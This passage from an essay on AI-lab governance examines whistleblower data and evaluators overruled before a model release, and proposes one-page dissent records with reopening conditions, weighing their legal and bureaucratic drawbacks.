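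The 82% figure is a weak measure of silence about model risks. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked at a lab that builds large models, and an accuracy concern could be about a sales slide. The question's wording also gave fear as the reason for silence, so someone who kept quiet because objecting seemed pointless could not answer accurately. The survey therefore can't separate fear from futility, a distinction needed to understand why people who have seen an objection overruled might stay silent.

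AIWI also describes six named whistleblowers from AI and large technology companies, all of whom tried internal channels first, and 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, all of which came out through journalists. In one of the anonymous cases, people at OpenAI told the press in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released. The invented evaluator has the same complaint. OpenAI's current policy would treat an unauthorised disclosure to the press as misconduct.

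In another case, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, documents and email, and used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information. Companies have good reasons to look for leaks, but staff who know about such a tool may hesitate to write down a concern in an internal chat, where it would be most useful to their colleagues.

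The 22 cases can't show how often internal channels fail. AIWI selected them from more than 70 public cases, which would not include objections that a lab quietly accepted. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their accounts.

Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing, are relevant to whether employees can safely report internally first. AIWI cites 2021 data in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had done so, and adds that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation, since (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3, but the true ratio could be much smaller. One reason there could be a real difference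 is that managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about.

For a safety objection before a launch, starting inside is still the obvious choice, because only the company can delay the release by Thursday.

### Putting the objection in the release file

An employee could record a dissent even if no one had broken a rule. No AI lab has publicly committed to including rejected staff objections, and the reasons for rejecting them, in a model's release file, its published safety report or the board's papers. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern that reaches it, but the company's policy doesn't connect that log to the model's release. SB 53 requires labs to give their directors employees' reports every quarter, though only those that meet the law's definitions. It also requires labs to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the assessments need not mention internal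 disagreement.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and lists a draft of Anthropic's internal review of that report among its evidence. Anthropic chose to share the draft, and an internal review isn't necessarily a dissent. Still, the example shows that a lab can let an outsider read an internal review without publishing it.

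A useful record could fit on one page. Suppose the evaluator's lab has decided not to release any model that succeeds at more than 50% of the attempts in a network-attack test. The entry for her objection might look like this:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Objection | The lab does not know how well the final version can break into networks. She asks for two more weeks. |
| Evidence | The final version scored 28% and 31% on the two repeated tests. The earlier version scored 20% and 22%. Nine tests remain. |
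| Decider's reasons | Both new scores are far below the 50% limit, and the lab has promised customers a date. |
| What would reopen the question | A score above 40% on any remaining test. She finishes the tests within two weeks of release, and the executive meets her within a day of any such result. |

With the reopening condition in the last row, the evaluator gets most of the work she asked for, although later than she wanted, and both sides agree in advance what would prove her right. Without it, the executive's "no" is final, and the nine tests may never happen because everyone has moved on to the next model. A reopening condition is an easy way to provide the partial fix that kept her reporting in the earlier calculation. This is an inference, since nobody has tested it at a lab.

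If the findings of King and colleagues apply, the overruled employee may care less about the executive's written reasons than about how considerately he treats her. The reasons could matter more to colleagues who weren't in the meeting. The lab could send the page with those reasons to everyone who signs off on the release, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its non-concurrence forms.

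Dissent records would also let a lab check its own judgment. Suppose it overrules 20 objections in two years, and each objection states what later result would support it. If those results appear in eight cases, the lab's executives are probably too quick to dismiss warnings. If they appear in none, the evaluators may be too quick to ask for delays, and they can learn this from their own data without anyone telling them to keep quiet.

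The most serious argument against keeping written dissent records is that they create legal risk. If a customer is harmed, a plaintiff's lawyer could use a record showing that an executive knew of the specific risk and went ahead. The people suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have to allege parts of what happened inside the company without first-hand knowledge. A company with a complete file of objections might have to hand it over. Lawyers may therefore advise managers to settle objections in conversation, which would leave the objector with no written record to cite later.

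The risk is real, but the file can also help the company. An executive who can show that he weighed the evidence and set a condition for changing his mind looks more careful than one who has only his memory of doing so. A lab could also route the record through its lawyers to try to keep it confidential in court. But it would then generally have to restrict who sees the record, and colleagues would lose the explanation that might have kept them reporting.

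Records can also turn into a formality. If every release file has a box for dissent, most will contain the word "none", which could mean that nobody objected or that nobody dared to. Asking each evaluator a more specific question, such as "Which tests would you have run with two more weeks?", gets an answer even from someone who would never call herself a dissenter. Managers might also come to treat recording an objection as a substitute for dealing with it. The reopening condition guards against this only if someone other than the executive checks whether the lab has met it.

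An evaluator who expects lawyers, regulators or reporters to read her objection may also soften it, changing "We don't know whether this model can break into a hospital" to "Some cyber evaluations remain in progress". A manager who summarises it for the board may soften it further. The executive can then approve the release without noticing that anyone disagreed. Attaching her original text to any summary and letting her correct the summary before it goes out would address the manager's edits, but not the changes she makes before showing the objection to anyone.
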